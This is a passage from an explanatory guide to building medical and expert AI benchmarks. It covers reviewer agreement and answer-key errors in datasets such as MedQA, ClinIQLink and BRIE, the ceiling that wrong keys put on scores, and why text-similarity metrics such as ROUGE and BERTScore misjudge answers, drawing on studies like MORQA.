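The two reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 answers, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. By chance, they would both say "right" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the answers and both say "wrong" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44, much lower than the 90% agreement might suggest. It is low because, as the table shows, the reviewers agree on only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them calls wrong. If half the answers were wrong and the reviewers still agreed on 90, split evenly between right and wrong, kappa would be 0.80. It is therefore best to publish the whole table along with kappa.

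The MedQA recheck shows why the correction is needed. In 87.6% of cases, individual physicians agreed with a unanimous committee on whether the answer key was wrong, which the Google team describes as high agreement. But unanimous committees found wrong keys in only 2.9% of questions, so a physician who never reported an error would have agreed with them 97.1% of the time.

When two reviewers disagree, a third expert should read both sets of reasons and decide (adjudication). The builder also needs a rule for what stays in the dataset, and a lenient rule can undo much of the benefit of the second review.

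### ClinIQLink: half the pairs checked twice

Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2025) describe a larger review in *Overview of the ClinIQLink 2025 Shared Task on Medical Question-Answering*. Their pipeline, which included the model Llama 3.3 70B, produced about 20,000 question-answer pairs from open medical texts and linked each pair to its supporting passage. Paid medical students compared the answers with the passages and rated each pair's relevance to a general practitioner from 1 to 5. They could also write feedback or file a formal dispute.

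By 1 May 2025, the dataset contained 5,118 verified pairs. A second student had independently reviewed 2,505 of them, or 49% (the paper's text gives about 45%). The reviewed share was 78% for short-answer questions and between 42% and 47% for the other six formats. Disagreements were adjudicated, but the account of the review includes no kappa or other agreement figure.

Reviewers filed feedback notes on 601 pairs and disputes on 461, and the team held back all 1,062 for later review. If the 5,118 verified pairs don't include these, reviewers queried about 17% of the pairs they looked at. A feedback note may concern only the wording, so this figure isn't an error rate. The team also set aside 140 verified pairs that scored below 5 for relevance, which left 4,978 for testing.

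Holding back every disputed pair is a sensible precaution, but the remaining set may be easier than the original because reviewers are more likely to query difficult or controversial questions. Comparing pairs with their source passages can reveal a pair that misstates its source, but not a source that is wrong or out of date. Medical students are less likely than experienced doctors to notice such a problem on their own.

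ClinIQLink's organisers later used a second test that other benchmark builders could copy. They mixed the reference answers with answers from seven systems, in random order, and asked annotators to rank them all from best to worst. If annotators repeatedly rank a model's answer above the reference answer, the reference is worth rechecking.

### BRIE: checking the generator

Health records pose a harder problem, because the right answer may be spread over hundreds of notes. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate 675 question-answer pairs from 63,878 de-identified notes about 68 patients at Stanford Health Care. Each question is one a doctor might ask when admitting the patient, and each answer comes with a list of supporting facts from earlier notes.

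Fifteen physicians reviewed the pairs, with two independent reviewers for each. They judged the question, the answer and the supporting facts separately, on 14 criteria in all. The results include:

| Part | Criterion | Share of the 675 pairs that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Clinically relevant | 83.7% |
| Question | Consistent with the patient's record | 97.8% |
| Question | Phrased as a clinician would ask it | 73.3% |
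| Answer | Consistent with the patient's record | 92.0% |
| Answer | Complete | 89.8% |
| Supporting facts | Support the answer | 88.0% |

Separate criteria show the builder what to fix. Awkward phrasing was the most common and least serious fault, and reviewers suggested better wording. A reference answer that contradicts the record is more serious, because a model would lose marks for answering correctly.

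A third physician settled disagreements about clinical relevance. Cahoon and colleagues then kept the relevant pairs for which at least one reviewer had found no missing, invented or irrelevant information. They named the remaining 508 pairs, about three-quarters of the original set, BRIE.

Keeping a pair when at least one reviewer finds it free of errors is a lenient standard. Suppose each reviewer independently has an 80% chance of noticing a real error. A faulty pair is kept unless both reviewers notice the error, so its chance of being kept is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. If both reviewers had to find the pair free of errors, that chance would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The stricter rule would also discard more good pairs because of false alarms. Adjudicating every reported error would therefore have been better than either rule, though it would have taken more of the physicians' time.

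BRIE is a "living" benchmark because the team can run the same generator on new patients. Cahoon and colleagues regenerated the whole set from admissions two years later, without clinicians intervening, and found that it was about as difficult as before. Regenerating the set is a good defence against contamination but does less for accuracy. The physicians who reviewed the generated answers found that about 8% conflicted with the record and about 10% were incomplete, and a new edition that nobody reviews should have roughly the same faults. Similar difficulty doesn't rule that out, because wrong reference answers also make a benchmark harder. Physicians could find out with little effort by checking a random sample of each new edition.

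### Disputes, corrections and expiry dates

Users will find errors that the reviewers missed, but they need a way to report them and get them corrected. According to Chen and colleagues, 35 of the 56 medical benchmarks (63%) had no public feedback channel and 45 (80%) had no clear maintenance plan.

The models' answers can also help show which keys may be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, compared the answer keys of three exams with the models' answers. When at most one model agreed with the key, the researchers checked the original exam materials. They found two wrong keys among 25 multiple-choice questions from a high-school exam, and none among 48 questions from the other two exams. The remaining flagged questions were hard, relied on an image, or referred to another question.

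This method is quick but biased. It misses wrong reference answers when the models make the same mistake or have memorised the wrong answer, and the corrections it does produce nearly always raise the models' scores. A builder who uses it should also check a random sample of questions on which the models' answers were marked correct. A person should make the final decision from the source, because otherwise the answer key would depend on the models it is used to test.

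Each correction needs a version number and a short record of the old answer, the new answer, the reason and the date. The builder should then rescore every model from its stored answers. If 3% of the original reference answers were wrong, a model that always answered correctly would rise from 97% to 100% when the builder fixed them. Comparing its new score with another model's old one could show a lead that doesn't exist.

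Giving each question an expiry date guards against answers made outdated by new guidance. The builder can use the guideline's own review date or a date a year ahead, and stop scoring the question after that date until someone has confirmed the answer. The British anaphylaxis guideline, for example, is past its review date but still current, so a question based on it could return to use after a quick check.

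### What relabelling found in well-known benchmarks

Several teams have rechecked the answer keys of popular benchmarks. Google's researchers had committees of three physicians review the 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set. Counting only unanimous votes, they found missing information in 3.8% of questions (about 48), a likely wrong key in 2.9% (about 37), and more than one acceptable answer in 0.7% (about 9).

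When the team used majority votes instead, it discarded up to 20.9% of the questions. The large difference suggests that many MedQA questions are debatable but not clearly wrong. The physicians were generalists who took a little over four minutes per question on average, and nobody told them to consult references, so they were probably wrong about some specialist questions.

Google's model, Med-Gemini, scored 91.1% on the original set, 91.8% after cleaning by unanimous vote and 92.9% after cleaning by majority vote. These gains are small, but Med-Gemini had beaten the previous record by only 0.9 points. Errors in the answer key can change which of two good models ranks higher, though they hardly affect a comparison between a good model and a poor one.

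Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, they estimated that 6.49% of the full set contains errors. Of the virology questions they checked, 57% contained errors. They published the rechecked questions as MMLU-Redux.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. Its reviewers were expected to check whether an answer made sense, unless they lacked the background or solving the question would take more than five minutes. They were expected to spend three to five minutes on a whole review. For questions at the limit of expert knowledge, accuracy therefore depends largely on the person who submitted the question.

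The selection process probably raised the share of wrong keys. The organisers discarded exact-match questions (those with a short answer that a program can check) if a model's answer matched the key, and a question with a wrong key nearly always passes that filter. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 50/240, or 21%. Any benchmark that keeps only questions that current models fail therefore needs unusually careful checking.

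*HLE-Verified* (2026) tries to repair the exam. Two independent expert teams proposed corrections to each faulty item, first to the question, then to the worked solution, then to the final answer. Experts reconciled the two proposals and recorded what had changed and why. If a repair would have altered what the question was meant to test, the teams marked the item as beyond repair. In all, 1,143 items, or 46% of the exam, needed revision and passed a second check. Many revisions may have concerned only the wording or the worked solution, so 46% isn't necessarily the share of answers that were wrong. Still, scores on the original and revised exams are not comparable.

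### The highest score an accurate model can get

If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores 95%, because their answers to those questions are marked wrong.

More generally, let *e* be the share of wrong keys, *a* the share of questions that the model truly gets right, and *m* the chance that a mistaken answer happens to match a wrong key. If the model does equally well on faulty and sound questions, its expected score is:

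score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*) × *e* × *m*

Suppose *e* = 0.05 and *m* = 1/3, the value for a random guess among the three false options. A model that is actually right 90% of the time then scores 85.5% + 0.2% = 85.7%, and a perfect model (*a* = 1) scores 95%.

A model can score above 95% on this benchmark only by matching some of the wrong answers in the key, so a higher score in this range can be a sign of a less accurate model. To score 98%, for example, a model must match the key on at least three of the five faulty questions in every hundred. It may have memorised the keys, or it may share a misconception with the person who wrote them.

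If 2.9% of MedQA's answer keys are wrong, as estimated, the ceiling is about 97.1%, or a little lower if missing figures force models to guess. Scores on Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard leveled off near there. In April 2026, OpenAI's o1 led with 96.5%, followed by GPT 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.4% each. Since o1 dates from 2024, faults in the test explain the plateau better than a lack of progress in the models. Vals AI's version also looks at bias in medical questions, so its ceiling may differ slightly. The company has stopped running the test on new models because the scores no longer separate them.

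### OpenEvidence's 100% on MedQA

In September 2026, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, announced that its Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* reports the company's claim that no model had done so before. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%.

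The full test set has 1,273 questions, and even Google's strictest filter would leave about 1,007, so the 660 questions match neither set. TechTarget doesn't report how OpenEvidence chose them or which version of the answer key it used, and what the score means depends a lot on both.

If the 660 questions were a random sample with the original keys, about 19 of the keys (2.9%) should be wrong. The chance that such a sample would include none of the 37 suspected wrong keys is less than one in a billion. To score 100%, Darwin would have had to give the same wrong answer as every faulty key in the sample. The 2.9% estimate might be too high, since the physicians made mistakes too, but an accurate model could reach 100% only if nearly all the suspected wrong keys were right.

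Alternatively, someone may have removed or corrected the doubtful questions, in which case a score of 100% could be legitimate. This seems more likely, because someone must have selected the 660 questions and because the other models' scores are so high. GPT-5.6 Sol missed only six questions, so if 19 reference answers were wrong, it must have given at least 13 of those wrong answers. Memorisation could still explain such matches in all four models, since MedQA has been online for years. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* recounts that OpenEvidence made a similar argument in response to an unfavourable comparison, objecting that other models had already been exposed to common benchmark questions and their answers.

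Even with perfect answer keys and no contamination, the result wouldn't establish that Darwin is better than its closest rival, Claude Fable 5. Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly, and Claude Fable 5's 99.7% corresponds to 658. If the models were equally good, each of the two questions that separate them would be equally likely to favour either model, so both would favour the same one half the time. A perfect score also doesn't rule out mistakes on similar questions. With no errors in *n* questions, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*, which here is 0.45%, or about one question in 220.

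A score of 100% on a cleaned set would mean that Darwin can reliably choose the accepted answer to this kind of exam question. It would be weak evidence of how well Darwin handles harder or more open tasks, where Fierce Healthcare reports lower scores of 72.8% on MedXpertQA, 82.7% on HealthBench Professional and 87.2% on NOHARM. OpenEvidence also cautions that these benchmarks test models working alone, whereas doctors use its tools to support their own judgement.

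## Why general text-similarity scores mislead

Once the reference answers are reliable, a benchmark builder needs a way to compare them with the models' answers. General metrics are the cheapest option because they need no experts and run on an ordinary computer. They also give the same answer the same score every time. But good answers to expert questions often differ substantially from the reference, and researchers developed most of these metrics for translations and summaries, where a good text usually stays close to it.

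### Counting shared words: BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004) count the word sequences that an answer shares with the reference. A sequence of *n* words is an *n*-gram, so "thigh" is a 1-gram and "outer thigh" is a 2-gram.

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count 1-grams and 2-grams. One formula gives their F1 directly:

ROUGE-N F1 = 2 × shared *n*-grams / (*n*-grams in the answer + *n*-grams in the reference)

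ROUGE-L instead uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

BLEU uses precision instead of F1. It takes the precision for sequences of one, two, three and four words (*p*₁ to *p*₄) and multiplies their geometric mean by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

The penalty is 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* is the length of the answer. Without the penalty, a very short answer could get a perfect score.

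Ignoring punctuation and capital letters, the three anaphylaxis answers get these scores:

| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (correct, reworded) | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Answer B (tenfold overdose) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Answer C (delays the injection) | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

All four scores rank the overdose (answer B) first and the only correct answer (A) last. Answer B and the reference have 19 words each and share 18, so B's ROUGE-1 score is 18/19. Answer C shares 13 of its 16 words. Answer A shares only 9 of its 23, and most of those are everyday words such as "the", "if" and "is". A's BLEU score is zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. BLEU is meant for counts pooled over many sentences, and programs that score single sentences usually adjust the formula to avoid such zeros.

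### Comparing embeddings: BERTScore and BLEURT

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact matches with embeddings. A language model, originally BERT, computes an embedding for every token in both texts. The embeddings depend on context, so "cold" gets different numbers in "a cold drink" and "a bad cold". The program then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities. For a reference with *m* tokens and an answer with *n* tokens:

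Recall = (1/*m*) × the sum, over the reference's tokens, of each token's highest cosine similarity with any token in the answer

Precision = (1/*n*) × the sum, over the answer's tokens, of each token's highest cosine similarity with any token in the reference

BERTScore is usually reported as the F1 of precision and recall. Suppose the reference is "adrenaline first" and the answer is "epinephrine first". If the two drug names have a similarity of 0.90 and the two uses of "first" have a similarity of 0.96, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.93. ROUGE-1 would be 0.50. An optional weighting gives rare tokens more influence on BERTScore than common ones.

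BLEURT is itself a trained model that reads both texts and outputs a score. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, trained it in four steps:

1. They started from BERT, which had already learned from ordinary text.
2. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered versions. To do this, they had BERT fill in blanks, translated passages into another language and back, and deleted words.
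3. They trained the model to predict nine signals for each pair of texts. These include the pair's BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values and the verdict of an entailment model.
4. They trained it further on people's ratings of translations, minimising the squared difference between its score and the human rating.

BLEURT was trained partly to predict the scores of older metrics, so it may have picked up some of their weaknesses. It was then trained on human ratings, mostly of translated news, so it learned little about medical or legal mistakes.

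These metrics did well on the task they were built for. On translations into English from a 2017 competition, the average Pearson correlation with human ratings of single sentences was 0.48 for BLEU, 0.77 for the better version of BERTScore and 0.82 for BLEURT. The correlations for medical answers are much lower, for several reasons.

### Synonyms, negation, numbers and length

Synonyms are the best-known problem with word counting. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference. Embeddings help with cases like this. They help less with Answer A's "500 micrograms", because recognising it as 0.5 mg takes a unit conversion, which none of these metrics performs. Embeddings can also lead a metric to overrate an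 answer, because words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings, even opposites such as "raise" and "lower".

One or two words of negation can reverse the meaning of a whole answer. Adding "Do not" to the start of the anaphylaxis reference gives a ROUGE-1 score of 38/40, or 0.95, about the same as the overdose example. Trained metrics have also had trouble with negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh, 2023) gives an example in which BLEURT-20, a later version of BLEURT, scored a reworded and negated sentence at 0.67.

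They also trained a small version of BLEURT on about 62,000 sentence pairs, most of them negations and paraphrases, and called the result NegBLEURT. They then tested how strongly it reacted to various kinds of damage in translated sentences. A larger number means a stronger reaction. The two metrics use different scales, so the comparison works only within a column:

| Change to the sentence | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
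|---|---|---|
| Replaced by an unrelated sentence | 0.81 | 1.64 |
| Negated | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| A word replaced by its opposite | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| A number replaced | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| All capital letters removed | 0.08 | 0.00 |

BLEURT-20 scores changed more when capital letters were missing than when a number was wrong. The extra training largely fixed the problem with negation but did little for numbers, which suggests that builders can't assume a fix for one kind of error will work for others.

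The most serious weakness of similarity scores is probably how they handle numbers such as drug doses, prices and legal deadlines. In a 19-token text, each token contributes about 5% of an unweighted average, so even a metric that gave the wrong dose no credit would score Answer B at about 0.95. In practice the wrong dose gets plenty of credit, because BERT's tokenizer splits "0.5" into "0", "." and "5", and the 5 in Answer B's "5 mg" can be matched with the 5 in the reference.

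*FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured this weakness in financial text by changing only the numbers in sentences from company filings, news and social media. BERTScore gave a score of 0.97 to two sentences reporting revenue increases of 2% and 20%. It also rated increases of 4% and 40% as more alike (0.976) than increases of 3.56% and 4% (0.964).

BERTScore is somewhat sensitive to numbers. Huang and colleagues compared each original sentence with the altered version closest to it in value and with the one furthest away. BERTScore ranked the closer version higher in 92% of cases when the changes were random, and in 83% when they followed set rules, such as shifting a date or adding a decimal place. When the team compared pairs built from different sentences, accuracy on the rule-based changes fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. That test is harsh because it measures the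 size of a change by subtraction, so a change from $1,000 to $1,010 counts as larger than one from $2 to $8. A sensible metric might rank them the other way. Using a version of BERT trained on financial documents changed the results by less than two percentage points.

Length also affects the score, even when every statement is right. "Intramuscular adrenaline 0.5 mg" correctly answers the question about the first drug, but its ROUGE-1 score is 0.35 because it leaves out most of the reference's words. An answer that repeated the full reference and added 81 words of sound explanation would score 0.32. When two models write answers of different lengths, a general metric may mostly measure which model's answers are closer in length to the references.

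BERTScore is also hard to interpret because its values fall in a narrow range. Cosine similarity can run from −1 to 1, but even unrelated sentences often get a high BERTScore. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version. They average the scores of a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline *b*, and convert each score *s* to (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). If *b* were 0.80, a raw score of 0.97 would become 0.85 and a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.50. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change their order, so an answer that gives an overdose will still score above a correct answer if it did before rescaling.

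### MORQA: general metrics against doctors' ratings

These examples show that the metrics can fail, but not how often that matters with real answers. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics with expert ratings of answers to medical questions in English and Chinese. Two of its datasets, DermaVQA (skin problems) and WoundcareVQA (wounds), pair patients' questions with photographs and exist in both languages. LiveQA has English questions that the public sent to the US National Institutes of Health, and MedDialog has Chinese questions that patients asked doctors online.

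GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat, all now old models, wrote the answers for every collection except LiveQA. For LiveQA, the team reused answers and ratings from a 2017 competition. Two dermatologists rated the English DermaVQA answers, and a surgeon and an emergency doctor rated the English WoundcareVQA test answers. All four gave scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for overall quality and for five other criteria, including factual accuracy and completeness. One person with medical school training but no residency rated the Chinese answers for writing style and factual consistency with the references.

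MORQA contains 16,041 expert judgements, but that figure counts every combination of answer, criterion and rater. For example, the 300 English answers in the DermaVQA test set, scored on six criteria by two raters, contribute 300 × 6 × 2 = 3,600. The number of references per question varies between datasets. WoundcareVQA's test set has three per question and DermaVQA's has about nine. LiveQA has 62 references for 40 questions, and MedDialog has one per question, even though the MORQA paper's summary describes two to four or more.

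Yim and colleagues summarise each metric by the average of its Kendall, Pearson and Spearman correlations with the ratings. That mixes three different scales, but it is fair enough for comparing metrics on the same answers. BERTScore and BLEURT use the best match among the references here:

| | DermaVQA, English | LiveQA, English | WoundcareVQA, English | DermaVQA, Chinese | MedDialog, Chinese | WoundcareVQA, Chinese |
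|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| BLEU (a variant) | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| BLEURT | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
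| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The English figures are for overall quality and the Chinese ones for factual consistency.

ROUGE-1, which is still common in published benchmarks, was nearly useless on the English skin questions. The three judges were more consistent than any general metric, but even the highest correlation in the table, 0.43, leaves a lot of disagreement over individual answers.

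In the final version, published in May at the LREC language-resources conference, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2026) conclude that model judges "significantly outperform traditional metrics". The results support this clearly for wound care, but less well elsewhere. On LiveQA, BERTScore did better than two of the three judges and nearly tied with the best. On the English skin questions, BLEURT came within 0.01 of GPT-4o. On MedDialog, BERTScore beat all the judges, perhaps because the answers are short, the explanation the team suggests for the Chinese results. The team tested whether each correlation differs from zero, not whether a judge's correlation is higher than a metric's. With 300 answers, a correlation near 0.4 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way, so most of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

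Using a language model as the judge doesn't guarantee a better score either. The team tested a fourth judge, Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for grading. Its correlation was lower than BERTScore's on all six sets, at 0.14 against 0.33 on the English skin questions. The results also depend on what the experts are rating. When the dermatologists rated completeness, BERTScore and BLEURT agreed with them slightly better than GPT-4o, Gemini or DeepSeek did.

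MORQA also reports how often each metric agreed with the experts on which of two systems' answers was better, or that the two tied. The judges look much better on this measure than on the correlations. On LiveQA, GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 65% of the pairs and BERTScore on 29%, although their correlations were 0.39 and 0.41. Much of the gap probably comes from the treatment of ties. For general metrics, MORQA counted any difference under 0.05 as a tie. BERTScore has a narrow range, so a real difference in quality may change it by less than that. Most of the judges' gradings used the same three grades as the doctors, so ties occurred without a cut-off. The cut-off for general metrics should have depended on each metric's usual spread, and the correlations are the fairer comparison.

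### A doctor's answer scored as if it were a model's

WoundcareVQA has three doctors' answers to each test question, so Yim and colleagues could hold one back and score it against the other two. They then scored GPT-4o's answers against all three. The English results were:

| | A doctor's answer | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| BERTScore | 0.66 | 0.66 |
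| GPT-4o as judge | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Human experts | 0.975 | 0.86 |

The experts preferred the doctors, but the doctors did not lead on any of the automatic scores. The contrast was sharper in Chinese, where the experts' score for GPT-4o fell to 0.66 while its ROUGE-L score was more than twice the doctors' (0.50 against 0.23).

The comparison gives GPT-4o a small advantage because its answers had three references to match and the doctors' had two. The human figures also measure slightly different things, since 0.975 is the share of colleagues' answers that a doctor found acceptable and 0.86 appears to be an average rating. In one row, GPT-4o also graded its own work, which may have helped it.

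Even so, the test helps to interpret scores. If a competent doctor scores 0.66, a model with the same score isn't "66% correct", and a model that scores 0.75 may only be better at imitating the references' style. Any builder who has several references per question can run the same check in an afternoon. The check should use the same number of references for people and models, and its result is worth publishing next to the models' scores.

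### What the references add

MORQA suggests that capable judges do better with references, so the references may not be the cause of a low correlation. It tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges with three, two, one or no references for each question. Without references, the judges still had the patient's question and photographs.

| References | GPT-4o, DermaVQA | Gemini, DermaVQA | GPT-4o, WoundcareVQA | Gemini, WoundcareVQA |
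|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

On the skin questions, removing the doctors' reference answers cut GPT-4o's average correlation from 0.38 to 0.18, well below the 0.33 that BERTScore reached with references. Much of the judges' apparent skill therefore came from those answers. Newer judge models have more medical knowledge and may depend on references less.

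Extra references helped on wound care but not on skin problems. Yim and colleagues suggest that the skin references vary too much. Some came from an online forum, and doctors looking at the same photograph may name different conditions. A judge with three conflicting references could accept an answer that matches the weakest one. Adding references therefore helps only if each one is good enough to use on its own, which is another reason to check them first.

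### Astronomy problems and model averages

MORQA's models are old, and its answers are mostly short. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, by Lama, Das and colleagues (2026), tests newer models on longer reasoning. The team collected 300 free-response problems from the US astronomy olympiad, 204 of which need no image. Fourteen models answered those 204, and GPT-5 judged each answer correct, partly correct or incorrect by comparing it with the official solution. GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 0.71, while the best model specialised in astronomy scored 0.33.

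The team then compared each model's average judged score with its average on four similarity measures:

| Measure | Pearson correlation with judged correctness |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.68 |
| Cosine similarity of whole-answer embeddings | 0.66 |
| BERTScore | −0.11 |
| BLEU | −0.60 |

BERTScore was almost unrelated to correctness, while the cruder ROUGE-L correlated with it moderately well (0.68). This is roughly the reverse of MORQA, where BERTScore beat ROUGE-L on all six sets. The result doesn't show that ROUGE-L is the right metric for science, because with only 14 models the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. Individual models also break the pattern. Llama 3.2 1B had a higher ROUGE-L than GPT-OSS 20B (0.17 against 0.15), but a much lower judged score (0.03 against 0.33).

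BLEU's negative correlation means models with higher BLEU scores tended to be wrong more often. All the BLEU scores were below 0.03, so small differences in wording or layout could determine how the models ranked. Nearly all the rescaled BERTScores were below zero, which means the models' answers resembled the official solutions less than two random sentences resemble each other. Scores in that range probably reflect differences in format, such as formulas and length, more than differences in physics.

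GPT-5 judged correctness here, rather than a panel of astronomers. When Lama and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade five of the models, its verdicts matched GPT-5's on 61% to 88% of the answers, depending on the model, and the two leading models stayed in front. A different judge might therefore change the correlations somewhat, but BERTScore would probably still not be a good measure of correctness.

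The team read selected answers, and these help explain the result. Some started from the right physical relation and then made a mistake in algebra, units or scale, so they can share most of their vocabulary with the official solution despite being wrong. But a correct answer may reach the same number as the official solution by another route.

### Where general metrics still help

Averaging over many texts can make a weak metric useful, but only on a suitable task. In the 2018 translation data that Zhang and colleagues used, the correlation between systems' average scores and human ratings was at least 0.97 for both BLEU and BERTScore in six of the seven languages translated into English. The exception was Turkish, which had only five systems. The astronomy correlations also compare averages, but they range from −0.60 to 0.68. They are probably lower because good solutions to a physics problem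 can vary much more than good translations of a sentence, which have to follow the source closely.

General metrics are reasonable for comparing versions of one translation or summary system over a large test set. They also help detect sudden failures. If a software update causes a model to return empty, cut-off or wrong-language answers, its average ROUGE score will drop at once. High word overlap can reveal duplicate questions in a dataset or an answer that a model has copied. The scores are also a useful baseline because they are quick to compute and easy to reproduce. If a new medical metric agrees with experts no better than BERTScore does, it isn't worth the extra work.

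Similarity scores also seem suited to judging corrections of a single sentence. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on clinical notes in which trained annotators had planted one medical error. The models had to find the faulty sentence and rewrite it. The rewriting score was the mean of ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT. The best model, o1-mini, scored 0.69, and two practising doctors from an earlier study scored 0.71 and 0.45.

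The lower-scoring doctor was probably not much worse than the other, and more likely wrote sound corrections that were worded differently from the reference. This doctor was better at saying whether a note contained an error (80% against 72%) and about equally good at finding the sentence that contained it. Seven of the nine models also scored above this doctor.

Text that still contains the error can also score highly on a general metric. In one example from the same study, the faulty sentence diagnoses aortic stenosis and the corrected one diagnoses hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. The other 12 words in each sentence are identical. A program that returned the faulty sentence unchanged would get a ROUGE-1 score of 12/14, or 0.86, well above the best model's average of 0.67. Anyone who uses a general metric for this kind of task should also report the score for the unchanged text.

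## Scoring factual accuracy and reasoning separately

Answer B uses the right terms but gives ten times the right dose. One overall score can't show both facts, whichever metric produces it. A benchmark builder can score several qualities instead, but each extra score takes expert time and gives readers another number to interpret. A quality probably deserves its own score if it meets at least one of these conditions:

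- Experts rate it differently from the other qualities. If two sets of ratings always rise and fall together, one is enough.
- Systems rank differently on it.
- Failing it does a different kind of harm. A missing detail may only prompt another question, while a wrong dose can injure the patient.

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared twelve models in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*. OpenAI's o3 chose the correct answer most often, but experts gave the highest marks for reasoning to Google's MedGemma-27B, a much smaller model.

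A low correlation between two scores doesn't prove that they measure different qualities, because a score that is mostly noise will correlate weakly with any other score. The experts rating each quality also need to agree with each other.

### What an average hides

Suppose a benchmark gives each answer the average of four scores, each from 0 to 1:

| | Accuracy | Terminology | Completeness | Clarity | Average |
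|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer B (tenfold overdose) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A safe but vague answer | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 |

Answer B ranks first even though it recommends an overdose. A gate, which is a pass-or-fail check for safety-critical errors, prevents this by giving zero to any answer that fails, however good the rest is. Answer B then scores 0, and the vague answer still scores 0.70.

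Even when answers that fail the gate score zero, a model that gives some of them can still have the higher average across a benchmark. Suppose Model X gives 95 perfect answers and five like Answer B, while Model Y gives 100 safe answers that each score 0.90. The gate lowers X's average only from 0.99 to 0.95, which is still higher than Y's. The builder should therefore report the share of answers that fail the gate (5% for X, none for Y) separately, and decide in advance what share is acceptable.

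Gates also produce false alarms. If a gate has ten criteria, and the grader independently flags a false violation of each one in 2% of safe answers, then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of safe answers will fail. It is best to keep the list short, have experts write it before any model is tested, and have a person confirm each failure. A small test can also miss failures. By the 3/*n* rule, a model with no failures in 100 answers could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

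### Checking an answer claim by claim

A gate needs some way to find the errors, and so does any score for factual accuracy. The usual method has four steps:

1. **Split** the answer into claims. Answer B contains claims about the drug, the injection site, the dose and the second injection.
2. **Make each claim self-contained.** "Repeat after 5 minutes" becomes "in anaphylaxis, a second dose of adrenaline should follow after 5 minutes if the patient is no better".
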